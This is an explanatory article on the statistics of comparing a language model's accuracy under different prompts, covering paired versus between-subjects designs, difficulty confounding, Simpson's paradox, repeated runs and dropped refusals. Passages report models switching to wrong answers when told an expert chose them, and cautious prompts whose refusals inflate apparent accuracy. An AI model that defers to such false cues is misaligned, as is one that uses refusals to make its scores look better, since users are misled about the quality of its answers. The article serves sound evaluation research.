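# Comparing a Model's Accuracy Under Different Prompts: The Same Questions or Different Ones

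## What do between-subjects and paired designs compare?

A large language model is a computer program that generates a reply to a piece of text, called the prompt. Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a set of problems with known answers, and the share it gets right is its accuracy. Accuracy depends on the model, the problems, and whatever else the prompt contains, such as an instruction to think step by step or a remark about how much is at stake. A prompt experiment changes one of these additions to the prompt and compares accuracy with and without the change. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, argues that benchmark tests are experiments and need the statistics that other sciences use for experiments, whether the researcher is comparing two models or two prompts.

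Suppose a researcher wants to know whether threatening a model changes how well it answers science questions. The baseline prompt is a multiple-choice question and an instruction to reply with one letter. The threat prompt adds a sentence telling the model that its operators will shut it down if the answer is wrong. A script compares each reply with the answer key and records 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The model scores 75% with the baseline prompt and 50% with the threat. To judge whether the threat did any harm, the researcher also needs to know which questions the model answered under each prompt.

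A question, which statisticians call an item, is one test problem with a gradable answer. A condition is one version of the prompt whose effect on accuracy the researcher is testing, so the example has two conditions. *PLanet* (2025), a grammar for describing how experiments assign treatments, uses the word "trial" for a single instance of a condition, which here means putting one question to the model once under one prompt.

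Repeat a trial and it may come out differently, because models normally choose each word partly at random. What stays put is the success probability, the chance that a given model answers a given question correctly under a given condition. Miller writes the score on question *i* as a sum,

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the average score over endless repetitions and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the particular run. With right-or-wrong scoring, $x_i$ is just the success probability. If it equals 0.7, the model scores 1 seven times in ten (luck of +0.3) and 0 three times in ten (luck of −0.7), and the luck averages out to zero.

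A question is difficult, in this sense, when the model under test is unlikely to answer it correctly. People may struggle with different questions. In *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 22 models and found that question writers' difficulty labels for one science benchmark were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

### The questions stand in for the people

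*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of studies on whether text from language models changes people's minds, uses psychology's standard terms for two kinds of experiment. In a between-subjects design, each participant receives only one kind of intervention. In a within-subjects design, the same participants receive several, so each person serves as their own control.

The terms "between-subjects" and "within-subjects" can mislead in a prompt experiment on a single model, because the same model answers every question. If the model counts as the subject, every such experiment is within-subjects, even one that tests the baseline prompt on algebra and the threat prompt on organic chemistry. The label therefore doesn't guarantee that the prompts were compared on the same questions.

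Questions can play the part that people play in a psychology experiment. There are many of them, they differ from one another much as people do, and the researcher decides which of them go with which prompt. A between-subjects design then tests each prompt on its own set of questions. A paired design asks every question with every prompt and compares the answers question by question. The United Nations University's *The Politeness Paradox* describes a paired experiment on rudeness, which put each of 50 questions to ChatGPT-4o in five tones, from very polite to very rude.

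Statisticians call what a researcher assigns to conditions an experimental unit. *A framework for classifying and visualising experimental designs* (Michaelides and Bate, 2026) defines it as the unit that independently receives a treatment, with findings unrelated to those from any other unit. In a between-subjects prompt experiment, that unit is the question. When one animal receives several treatments in turn, Michaelides and Bate take the animal on one occasion as the unit. By strict analogy, the unit in a paired prompt experiment is one question on one asking. The question links the two askings, and the researcher still needs many questions.

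Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, instead says that the experimental unit is the prompt condition when a study varies the prompt within one model. Taken literally, that would leave the threat experiment with two units, one for each condition, and no way to estimate error. But Lin also tells researchers who reuse questions across conditions to analyse the differences question by question, so the practical advice is the same.

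Lin's label is partly right, because wordings vary too. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) shows that rephrasing a request to count the items in a list can change how often a model counts correctly, even when the rephrasing should make no difference. An experiment with one threat and one baseline therefore tests only those two wordings. To support a claim about threats in general, an experiment needs a sample of threats, which makes the wordings units as well.

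The unit can also be a simulated person. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5 simulate respondents to a Bank of England survey. Each persona had an age, an income and a region, and the treatment was information about food and energy prices. "Subjects" is a natural word for these personas, but not for the units in a test of accuracy.

### Three layouts of the same experiment

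The tables below show three ways the threat experiment might have produced its 75% and 50%. A dash means the model was not given that question under that prompt.

Between-subjects:

| Question | Baseline | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 1 | – |
| 5 | – | 1 |
| 6 | – | 0 |
| 7 | – | 0 |
| 8 | – | 1 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% |

No row holds two scores, so the researcher can only compare the column averages. The threat may have made the model miss a question it would otherwise have got right, or questions 6 and 7 may be hard and the model would have missed them anyway. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to two candidates who sat different years' exams, where the one with the higher mark may have had the easier exam.

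Paired:

| Question | Baseline | Threat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | −25 points |

The average of the last column equals the gap between the other two averages, so the headline number is the same as before. But the researcher can now see that all of it comes from question 2, and that a harder set of questions cannot be the explanation. (Bad luck on question 2 still can be.)

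Partly overlapping:

| Question | Baseline | Threat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | |
| 2 | 1 | – | |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | – | 1 | |
| 6 | – | 0 | |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | |

This happens when a researcher draws a separate random subset of one benchmark for each prompt, or when some replies are missing. The overall gap is again 25 points, but there is no gap on the two questions the model answered under both prompts.

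In Michaelides and Bate's terms, questions in the between-subjects table are *nested* within prompts, because each question appears with only one prompt. Questions and prompts are *fully crossed* in the paired table and *partially crossed* in the overlapping one. In statistical software and textbooks, these terms determine which analysis fits.

### What "the effect of the threat" means

Scores are evidence about an effect, and it helps to define the effect without mentioning them. The usual tool is the idea of potential outcomes, which Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended into a general account of cause and effect. Each unit has one outcome that would occur with the treatment and another that would occur without it, and the effect on that unit is the difference. For a prompt experiment the natural outcome is the success probability. Write $p_i(1)$ for the success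 probability of question *i* under the threat and $p_i(0)$ for the same question under the baseline. The effect on question *i* is $p_i(1) - p_i(0)$, and the effect on a set of *n* questions is the average:

$$\tau_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_i(1) - p_i(0)\right]$$

Here are success probabilities that could lie behind the paired table.

| Question | Baseline | Threat | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
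| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.625 | −0.05 |

The threat lowers accuracy on these four questions by 5 points, although the single run showed a drop of 25 points. It also slightly raises accuracy on question 3, which the scores didn't show.

With people, a researcher can normally fill in only half of each such row. A patient who has taken the drug cannot go back and not take it, and as Wang notes, people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts. Because a first condition can affect the response to a second, psychologists often use a separate group for each. A language model that starts each trial in a fresh session has no memory of the last one, so a researcher can ask it question 2 both with and without the threat, as many times as the budget allows. If both versions go into one conversation,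 the first can affect the answer to the second, so Lin advises resetting the context between conditions.

The researcher usually sees only ones and zeros and has to estimate the probabilities of success from repeated runs. However, Miller points out that when a model answers a multiple-choice question without first writing out any reasoning, a researcher who can see the probability it assigns to each option can read off the probability of success directly.

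### These questions, or all questions like them

Suppose the researcher runs each of the four questions so many times that chance no longer affects the results, and the average effect on these questions is known to be −5 points. It would still not be certain that this threat makes this model worse at science questions in general. The effects on individual questions range from −20 to +5 points, and four other questions would have given a different average. If the four are treated as a random draw, the standard error of their average (the typical distance between such an average and the true one) is about 5.4 points, which is larger than the effect.

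*Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (2017) formally separates two targets, the average effect in the sample at hand ($\tau_S$ above) and the average effect in the infinite population that the sample came from ($\tau$). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in it. We can extend both definitions to prompts by subtraction. Benchmark accuracy under the threat minus benchmark accuracy under the baseline gives the effect on the fixed set, and the same subtraction with generalized accuracy gives the effect on the population.

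The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change whether a difference is significant. NIST reports that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only the uncertainty in generalized accuracy includes variation from which questions ended up in the benchmark. The same can happen with two prompts, as in the four-question example above.

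Which target a researcher needs depends on the claim they want to make. "The threat lowered this model's score on this benchmark" is about the fixed set, and enough repeated runs will establish whether it is true. The fixed set is also the right target for a company that will only ever ask the model the same 300 stock customer questions. But if the claim is "The threat makes this model worse at graduate-level science", the target is the population, and repeated runs on the same questions can't establish the claim unless the analysis also allows for the choice of questions.

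NIST leaves the decision to the evaluator, but Wang thinks the fixed set is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of open problems that matter in themselves. Wang's view seems the better default for prompt experiments, since hardly anyone who tests the effect of a threat in a prompt cares about the particular questions used. Psychologists treat their test materials the same way. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a psychology tutorial, describes the words or pictures in an experiment as a random sample of those the researcher could have shown.

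The weak point is the population, which Miller calls hypothetical and unseen. Benchmark authors rarely draw questions at random from a larger set. They write them and discard those that look too easy or ambiguous. Such a benchmark represents, at best, the questions the same people would have produced by the same procedure, which may differ greatly from "science questions". Still, a researcher who is unsure which target to adopt loses little by analysing the data for the population. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) notes that methods built for the population are typically conservative for the fixed set, meaning that their margins of error are, if anything, too wide.

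A between-subjects design can estimate either target. If the researcher takes eight questions and randomly assigns four to each prompt, the gap between the two averages is an unbiased estimate of the average effect on all eight. It is also an unbiased estimate of the effect on the population if the eight are a random sample from it. Any one estimate may be off, but the errors average to zero over repeated experiments. This depends on the random assignment. If the baseline questions come from one source and the threat questions from another, the gap mixes the effect of the threat with any existing difference in difficulty between the two sets.

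## How can different question samples distort the measured effect of a prompt?

When each prompt has its own questions, the gap in accuracy combines what the prompt did, how much harder one set of questions is than the other, and luck. A little algebra separates them. Call the baseline's questions set *A* and the threat's questions set *B*. Write $\bar p_A(0)$ for the average success probability of set *A* under the baseline, and $\bar p_B(1)$ for that of set *B* under the threat. Each observed accuracy is an average success probability plus the average luck of the run, $\bar\epsilon$, so the observed gap is

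$$G = \left[\bar p_B(1) + \bar\epsilon_B\right] - \left[\bar p_A(0) + \bar\epsilon_A\right]$$

Now add and subtract $\bar p_B(0)$, the average success probability that set *B* would have had under the baseline:

$$G = \underbrace{\bar p_B(1) - \bar p_B(0)}_{\text{prompt effect}} + \underbrace{\bar p_B(0) - \bar p_A(0)}_{\text{difficulty gap}} + \underbrace{\bar\epsilon_B - \bar\epsilon_A}_{\text{noise}}$$

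The difficulty gap is the difference in accuracy that would remain between the two sets if the researcher ran the baseline prompt on both an unlimited number of times. In a between-subjects design, the model never sees set *B* without the threat, so the researcher can't observe $\bar p_B(0)$ and can't separate the difficulty gap from the threat's effect. In a paired design, *A* and *B* are the same set, so the difficulty gap is zero.

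Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, and the threat has no effect. The baseline sample has 30 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and the threat sample has 20 easy and 30 hard. On average, the model answers 27 + 6 = 33 of the 50 baseline questions correctly (66%) and 18 + 9 = 27 of the 50 threat questions (54%). The 12-point difference comes entirely from the threat sample having more hard questions.

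Success probabilities on real questions are often further apart than 90% and 30%. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, five times each. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. If every easy question had a success probability of 1 and every hard one 0, the same imbalance of ten questions would produce a gap of 20 points instead of 12.

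### When the allocation follows difficulty

How much the difficulty gap matters depends on how the questions were assigned to the prompts. If harder questions were more likely to get the threat prompt, then difficulty influences both which prompt a question gets and whether the model answers it correctly. This is confounding in the strict sense, and collecting more data doesn't remove it. Suppose the researcher draws 5,000 questions per prompt from the same two sources, one with 60% easy questions and the other with 40%. Accuracy is still about 66% against 54%. The standard error of the gap is now only about 1 point, but the gap still includes the effect of difficulty.

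This can happen by accident. A researcher might run the baseline prompt on the first half of a file and the threat prompt on the second half, without noticing that the questions are sorted by topic. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a benchmark on the traditional Chinese fortune-telling system Bazi, has one group of questions on theory and another on cases. The six models tested got 58.8% of the theory questions right, but only 25.3% of the case questions. A prompt tested on the theory questions would therefore look much better than an equally effective prompt tested on the case questions.

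Code that looks harmless can also misallocate questions to prompts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models that grade other models' output change their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions. The study's script rotated through pairs of instruction templates in a fixed order, and it also alternated between items whose correct verdict was yes and items whose correct verdict was no. The two cycles ran in step, so each template pair always came with the same correct verdict, and two templates ended up with a 75/25 split of correct verdicts. A model that gave the same verdict every time would have appeared to respond strongly to the template. The study's other checks missed this fault. The researchers found it by asking what score a method with no understanding would get, which is a useful check for other studies too.

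Even in the corrected version, each item appears with only one pair of templates, so Bellibatlu and colleagues compare the two wordings within each item and do not claim that any template is more stable than another. If they had drawn a pair at random for each item, they could also have estimated differences between templates, though not very precisely.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) are similarly cautious about comparing languages in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, a study of misleading hints. They added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying, for example, that a subject expert had chosen a particular wrong option, and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the sentence switched to that option. The English questions came from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and the Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu ones from IndicMMLU-Pro, with 1,000 questions per language. Three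 of the four models switched more often on the Indic questions as a whole than on the English ones.

The higher Indic rates may reflect harder questions rather than greater suggestibility in Indian languages. The two sets are not translations of each other, and under the neutral prompt, which has no misleading sentence, the models got 62% of the English questions right and only 48% of the Indic ones. In any language, a misleading sentence may more easily change an answer that the model only weakly favors. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore make no causal claim about language. When they compared questions of roughly similar difficulty, the Indic rates were still higher, but the sets also differ in subject, answer options and translation.

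Their comparison of one misleading sentence with another is more reliable, because every question appeared with every sentence. Models switched to the wrong option 41.1% of the time when the sentence attributed that option to an expert and 12.5% when it attributed it to a majority. A difference in difficulty between the English and Indic questions can't explain this gap.

*HyperBrowseComp* (2026), which tests web-browsing agents in 13 languages, similarly warns that its failure rates don't isolate language ability because the questions differ between languages.

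### When a helpful prompt looks harmful

A difficulty gap can reverse the sign of an effect as well as exaggerate it. For example, the useless threat could be replaced with a hint that helps, raising the success probability from 90% to 95% on easy questions and from 30% to 40% on hard ones. This example uses the same unequal sets and ignores luck.

| Questions | Baseline | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 27 of 30 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
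| Hard | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| All | 33 of 50 (66%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

Accuracy is higher with the hint on both easy and hard questions, but 4 points lower overall. This is Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of statistical traps, includes a medical version in which a drug looks beneficial across all patients but is harmful within every age group.

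The decomposition shows where the 4 points come from. The hint raises accuracy on its own 50 questions by 8 points, and those questions are 12 points harder than the baseline's, so the total is −4. (A researcher could instead measure the effect on the baseline's questions. There the hint is worth only 7 points, because fewer of them are hard, and the difficulty gap under the hint is 11. The total is the same.)

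Some writers use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies it to results from testing whether training a model to be less biased about one characteristic makes it more biased about others. The overall figures showed no such side effect, but results worsened significantly in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. An average can hide losses like these even when both conditions use identical questions, because gains elsewhere cancel them. A complete reversal, as in the table, can't happen with identical questions, because the overall effect is then a weighted average of the effects on the groups, and an average of positive numbers can't be negative.

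### Comparing answers to the same question

Differences in question difficulty can also distort a comparison when the researcher doesn't assign the condition. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning helps. Comparing the accuracy of long and short chains can mislead, because hard questions tend to get both longer chains and more wrong answers. If the model in the running example wrote 2,000 characters on every easy question and 10,000 on every hard one, it would answer correctly 90% of the time with short chains and 30% with long ones, even if length had no effect on accuracy.

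Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, avoided this problem by comparing chains of reasoning within each question. They had ten models generate 16 chains for each of 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. They subtracted the average chain length for its question from each chain's length, and the question's average accuracy from the chain's score, then correlated the two differences. This tested whether chains that were longer than usual for their question also did better or worse than usual for it. In the invented example above, both differences in length would be zero and the apparent effect would disappear.

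In the real data, shorter chains were still right more often than longer chains on the same question, for most of the models and on both sets of questions. So difficulty can't fully explain why longer chains are wrong more often. One limitation of the method is that questions a model always gets right or always gets wrong can't show whether length is related to accuracy, so Feng and colleagues left them out.

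It also doesn't prove that length itself causes errors. Subtracting question averages removes anything that is constant for a question, such as its topic or difficulty, but not what varies between attempts. A model may write more because it has already made a mistake. The authors suspected something like this, and found that the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors more consistently than length did. When they removed abandoned lines from reasoning that had led to wrong answers, accuracy rose substantially. Because this was an experiment, it is better evidence about causes than the correlation with length.

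### When chance deals out the questions

Randomly assigning questions to prompts removes the confounding and makes the estimated accuracy gap unbiased. But an unbiased estimate is right only on average over many experiments, and researchers usually run just one, so their estimate can still be off by chance.

Suppose half the questions in a pool are easy and half are hard, with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 as before, and each prompt gets 50 questions at random. Wang uses the law of total variance to split the variance of a single answer into two parts. The question variance comes from differences in success probability between questions. Both probabilities lie 0.3 from the average of 0.6, so the question variance is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The sampling variance comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. For a question with success probability $p$, it equals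 $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.21 for the hard ones. The average is 0.15, which brings the total variance to 0.24.

With *n* questions per prompt and one answer to each, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(0.09 + 0.15)}{n}}$$

For *n* = 50 this is 9.8 points. The difficulty mix alone contributes 6 points and the model's own inconsistency contributes 7.7. (They don't add up to 9.8 because variances add and standard errors don't: $6^2 + 7.7^2$ is about $9.8^2$.)

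A standard error of 9.8 points gives a 95% margin of about 19 points either way, which is far too wide to detect a 5-point effect reliably. If the pool has exactly 100 questions, about 7% of random splits are at least as lopsided as the 30/20 against 20/30 in the running example. Chance variation in the answers adds to this imbalance, so a prompt that has no effect will show a gap of 12 points or more, in either direction, in roughly a quarter of such experiments. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 1,200 questions per prompt.

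The textbook standard error for a difference between two percentages depends only on the accuracies and the number of answers, so the researcher can compute it without knowing which questions are hard. Here it comes to 9.8 points. A margin of error computed this way already accounts for chance differences in difficulty between the two question samples, but not for systematic ones. The formula gives a similar number for the confounded example, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether the 12-point gap came from a random split or from two sources of unequal difficulty, and has to find out how the researcher assigned the questions.

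### A few questions asked many times

The textbook formula assumes that each answer is to a different question. Researchers with few questions often ask each one many times, since running a model is cheap and writing good questions isn't. This does reduce the sampling variance. It does nothing to the question variance, because asking a hard question again doesn't make it easier. With *R* runs per question, the standard error of the gap becomes

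$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(0.09 + \frac{0.15}{R}\right)}$$

Suppose the researcher draws 10 questions for each prompt at random from the same evenly mixed pool. The table compares this formula with the standard error from treating every answer as if it came from a new question.

| Runs per question | Answers per prompt | Naive standard error | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.9 points | 21.9 points |
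| 10 | 100 | 6.9 points | 14.5 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.2 points | 13.5 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.7 points | 13.4 points |

The first few runs of each question reduce the correct standard error, but further runs barely change it, while the naive standard error keeps shrinking towards zero. At 100 runs per question, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of six, and the 1,000 answers give about as much information as single answers to 26 different questions. With these numbers, a prompt that has no effect would produce a statistically significant difference on the usual test about three times in four. One extra hard question in either set shifts accuracy by 6 points, which is nearly three naive standard errors.

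Even 13.5 is only a rough guide to results on ten questions, because the usual margins of error assume a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against making that assumption with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The LeetCode study measured the error on real data. Zhou and colleagues had 495 answers from each model under a given prompt, five for each of 99 problems. Treating them as 495 independent answers gave margins of error about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. The error is much smaller than in the table because there were only five runs per problem. They also calculated that, for the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the margin by only 14%. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes answers less random, so repetition might help more in other experiments.

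For a claim about only those same 99 problems, the pooled margins were about twice as wide as they should have been, because pooling treats the stable differences between problems as run-to-run noise. Limiting the claim to the questions used works for a single score. It doesn't work for comparing two prompts tested on different sets of questions, because repeated runs then precisely measure the prompt effect plus the difference in difficulty between the sets.

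The same mistake occurs in psychology experiments on language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that counting repeated replies from one model as separate participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow, because those replies are not like replies from different people.

The same problem can arise without repetition if the questions are closely related. Miller gives the example of reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. Others are translations of one question into many languages, and the versions of a question generated from each template in GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark. A clustered standard error corrects for this by allowing for similarity within each group. It counts a group as one observation if all its scores rise and fall together, and equals the ordinary standard error if the scores within groups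 are unrelated.

Repeated runs are still useful for some purposes. *Beyond the Singular* (2025), for example, scores each question's difficulty by the share of correct answers over many runs. But a researcher who can collect 1,000 answers per prompt and has 1,000 suitable questions should ask each question once. The standard error of 2.2 points would then be correct.

### Dropping questions after the model has answered

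A researcher can test both prompts on the same questions and still compare accuracy on different ones, because the prompt can affect which answers are scored. Models sometimes refuse to answer, say they don't know, or reply in a form the grading script can't read, and researchers may be tempted to leave those replies out.

Suppose we ask all 50 of the earlier questions, 25 easy and 25 hard, under both prompts. Under the baseline, the model answers every question and gets 60% right on average. The second prompt tells it to be cautious, so it declines 20 of the hard questions, while its chance of success on the rest is unchanged. On the 30 questions it attempts, it gets 22.5 + 1.5 = 24 right on average, which is 80%. The cautious prompt seems to have raised accuracy by 20 points, but the share of all 50 questions answered correctly has fallen from 60% to 48%.

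Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, found this pattern in real models. They tested four prompts that encouraged different degrees of caution on a set of short factual questions. In all five models they compared, moving from the least to the most refusals raised accuracy among attempted questions and lowered the share of all questions answered correctly. Relative to its own average level, the first measure rose by 49% and the second fell by 80%. Someone who will act on every answer may care more about the first measure, while someone who needs as many correct answers as possible may care more about the second. But a rise in the first is not a sign that the model has become better at the questions.

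There is an exact formula for the distortion. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive it for a different measure, but the algebra holds for any score and any rule for keeping answers:

$$\text{average among kept} - \text{average among all} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{score},\ \text{kept})}{\text{share kept}}$$

The covariance measures how strongly keeping a question is associated with its score. In the cautious example, let the score for a refused question be the one the model would have got if it had answered. The model answers 60% of the questions, would get 60% of all questions right, and both answers and gets right 48%. The covariance is 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.12, and dividing by the 0.6 of questions kept gives 0.20, the 20 points above. If the model had refused easy and hard questions at the same rate, the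 covariance would have been zero, and dropping the refusals would not have distorted the measured accuracy on average.

Pan and Pan tested whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer by editing a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed as it should. Some researchers run this test only on questions the model originally got right. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, that restriction raised GLM-5.3's pass rate by 7.4 points. The number of operations in a problem, a rough measure of its difficulty, accounted for 42.8% of the increase. The rest could reflect difficulty that this measure misses, or something else.

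Unreadable replies can matter as much as refusals. In their study of misleading hints, Ravikiran and Vohra report 49.2% accuracy with the neutral prompt and 49.9% with a harmless filler sentence added. They warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts unreadable replies and refusals as wrong and the second leaves them out. With the filler, 5.4% of replies were invalid. Counting those as wrong lowers 49.9% to about 47.2%, so an apparent gain of 0.7 points becomes a loss of 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave invalid replies 11% of the time under the misleading sentences, and the same correction turns its drop of 5 points into one of nearly 10.

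Comparing the prompts only on questions that the model answered under both partly fixes this. In the cautious example, that leaves 25 easy questions and 5 hard ones. Accuracy on them is 80% with either prompt, which is correct because caution didn't change how well the model answers them. But this comparison leaves out the 20 questions the model declined. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested models on a medical task in which one refused a quarter of the items and others refused none. They report the comparison on shared items alongside a worst case in which every refusal counts against the model.

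The same idea gives limits for accuracy. If all 20 missing answers would have been wrong, the cautious prompt scores 48%, and if all would have been right, it scores 88%. The baseline scores 60%, so the effect on accuracy could be anything from −12 to +28 points. That range is too wide to be informative, but the answered questions alone can't narrow it because they don't show how the model would have done on the ones it declined.

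## How much precision is gained by asking the same questions?

Using the same questions with both prompts removes the difficulty gap and usually narrows the margin of error. How much it narrows depends on how closely the two prompts' scores agree from question to question and how many times the researcher runs each question.

### What subtraction removes

A paired analysis averages the differences $d_i = s_i(1) - s_i(0)$ between each question's score under the threat and its score under the baseline. For any two quantities, the variance of the difference is

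$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = \operatorname{Var}(s(1)) + \operatorname{Var}(s(0)) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(s(1), s(0))$$

The covariance measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. In a between-subjects design, nothing links a question in one set to a question in the other, so the covariance is zero and the variances simply add. In a paired design it is usually positive, because a question that is hard with the baseline prompt tends to be hard with the threat as well. If the scores have the same variance $V$ under each prompt and a correlation of $\rho$, the covariance is $\rho V$ and

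$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = 2V(1-\rho)$$

The unpaired variance is $2V$, so pairing multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and cuts the standard error by 29%. Pairing gains nothing if the correlation is zero and would increase the variance if it were negative, but the threat would have to make the hard questions easier than the easy ones, or something close to it, to produce a negative correlation.

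In the running example, half the questions have a success probability of 0.9 and half 0.3, and the threat has no effect. The variance of a single score is 0.24, of which 0.09 is question variance and 0.15 is sampling variance. The two scores on a question share its success probability but are otherwise independent, so their covariance equals the question variance, 0.09, and their correlation is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. The variance of their difference is then 2 × 0.24 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.30. With 50 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 7.7 points, compared with 9.8 for two separate sets of 50.

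That is a fairly modest gain, because pairing doesn't remove the random variation in each run. A question with a success probability of 0.3 can easily be answered correctly under the baseline and incorrectly under the threat even if the threat has no effect. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the question's difficulty, but the sampling variances of the two runs add up, so the remaining variance is 0.30, twice the sampling variance of 0.15.

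Subtraction also leaves in any real differences in what the prompt does to different questions. Write $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ for the average sampling variance under the baseline and the threat, and suppose the researcher runs each question $R$ times under each prompt and averages the scores. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\left[p(1) - p(0)\right]}_{\text{differences in effect}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2}{R}}_{\text{luck}}$$

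The "differences in effect" term is the paired question variance. It is zero if the threat changes every question's probability of success by the same amount, no matter how much the questions differ in difficulty.

### Why pairing and repeated runs work well together

Repeated runs shrink the luck term, so they remove most of the error that remains after pairing. The table gives the standard error of the accuracy gap, in percentage points, for 50 questions per prompt, assuming the threat has no effect.

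| Runs per question | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

With different questions, the standard error can never fall below 6 points. With the same questions, there is no such floor.

In this example, pairing reduces the variance by 0.18, twice the question variance, however many runs each question gets. That is 38% of the unpaired variance with one run per question (0.48) and 86% with ten (0.21). Going from one run to ten reduces the variance of either design by 0.27, which is a little over half of the unpaired variance and 90% of the paired variance.

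Repeated runs can therefore improve precision far more in a paired design than in a between-subjects one. Suppose the researcher can collect 1,000 answers in total. Asking 500 questions once under each prompt gives a paired standard error of 2.4 points, and so does asking 50 questions ten times under each prompt.

Differences between questions no longer cancel completely when the prompt's effect varies from question to question. Suppose the threat raises the success probability by 10 points on half the easy questions and half the hard ones, and lowers it by 10 points on the rest. The average effect is still zero, but the paired question variance is now $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The average sampling variance under the threat falls from 0.15 to 0.14. With 50 questions and one run, the standard error is 7.7 points, the same as before. With ten runs, it is 2.8 points instead of 2.4. As the number of runs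 grows, it approaches 1.4 points, and only more questions can reduce it further.

This floor applies only to claims about the population of questions. For a claim about these 50 questions alone, the standard error with ten runs is 2.4 points.

Luck can make a prompt seem to help a lot on some questions and hurt a lot on others. With five runs per question and a threat that has no effect, the question-by-question differences still have a variance of 0.30/5 = 0.06, or a standard deviation of 24 points. Wang recommends estimating the variance due to luck from the scatter between runs of the same question and subtracting it. In a test with real answers to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, estimates of the paired question variance from five runs were typically off by 70% without this correction, even when the resampled data had 2,000 questions. Adding questions doesn't fix this, because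 every question contributes the same bias.

### The case for pairing in model tests

Paired comparisons are an old idea in statistics, but the recommendation to use them routinely for language models comes largely from Miller's guide of November 2024. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary for general readers, calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance, because anyone who has already run two models, or two prompts, on the same benchmark and kept the score on each question only has to subtract one score from the other.

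Anthropic reports that the question scores of leading models on popular benchmarks had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. By the formula above, pairing then removes 30% to 70% of the variance. Without pairing, a researcher would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many questions per model to get the same precision.

Miller's worked example understates the benefit. In it, each model's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their variance is 1/12. On separate questions, the variance of the difference between two models is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. If the models answer the same questions and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 1/24, and subtracting it twice leaves 1/12. Miller gives 1/9, a reduction of one third, but the paper's formula gives a reduction of one half. The same error inflates the number of questions in the paper's sample-size example by a third.

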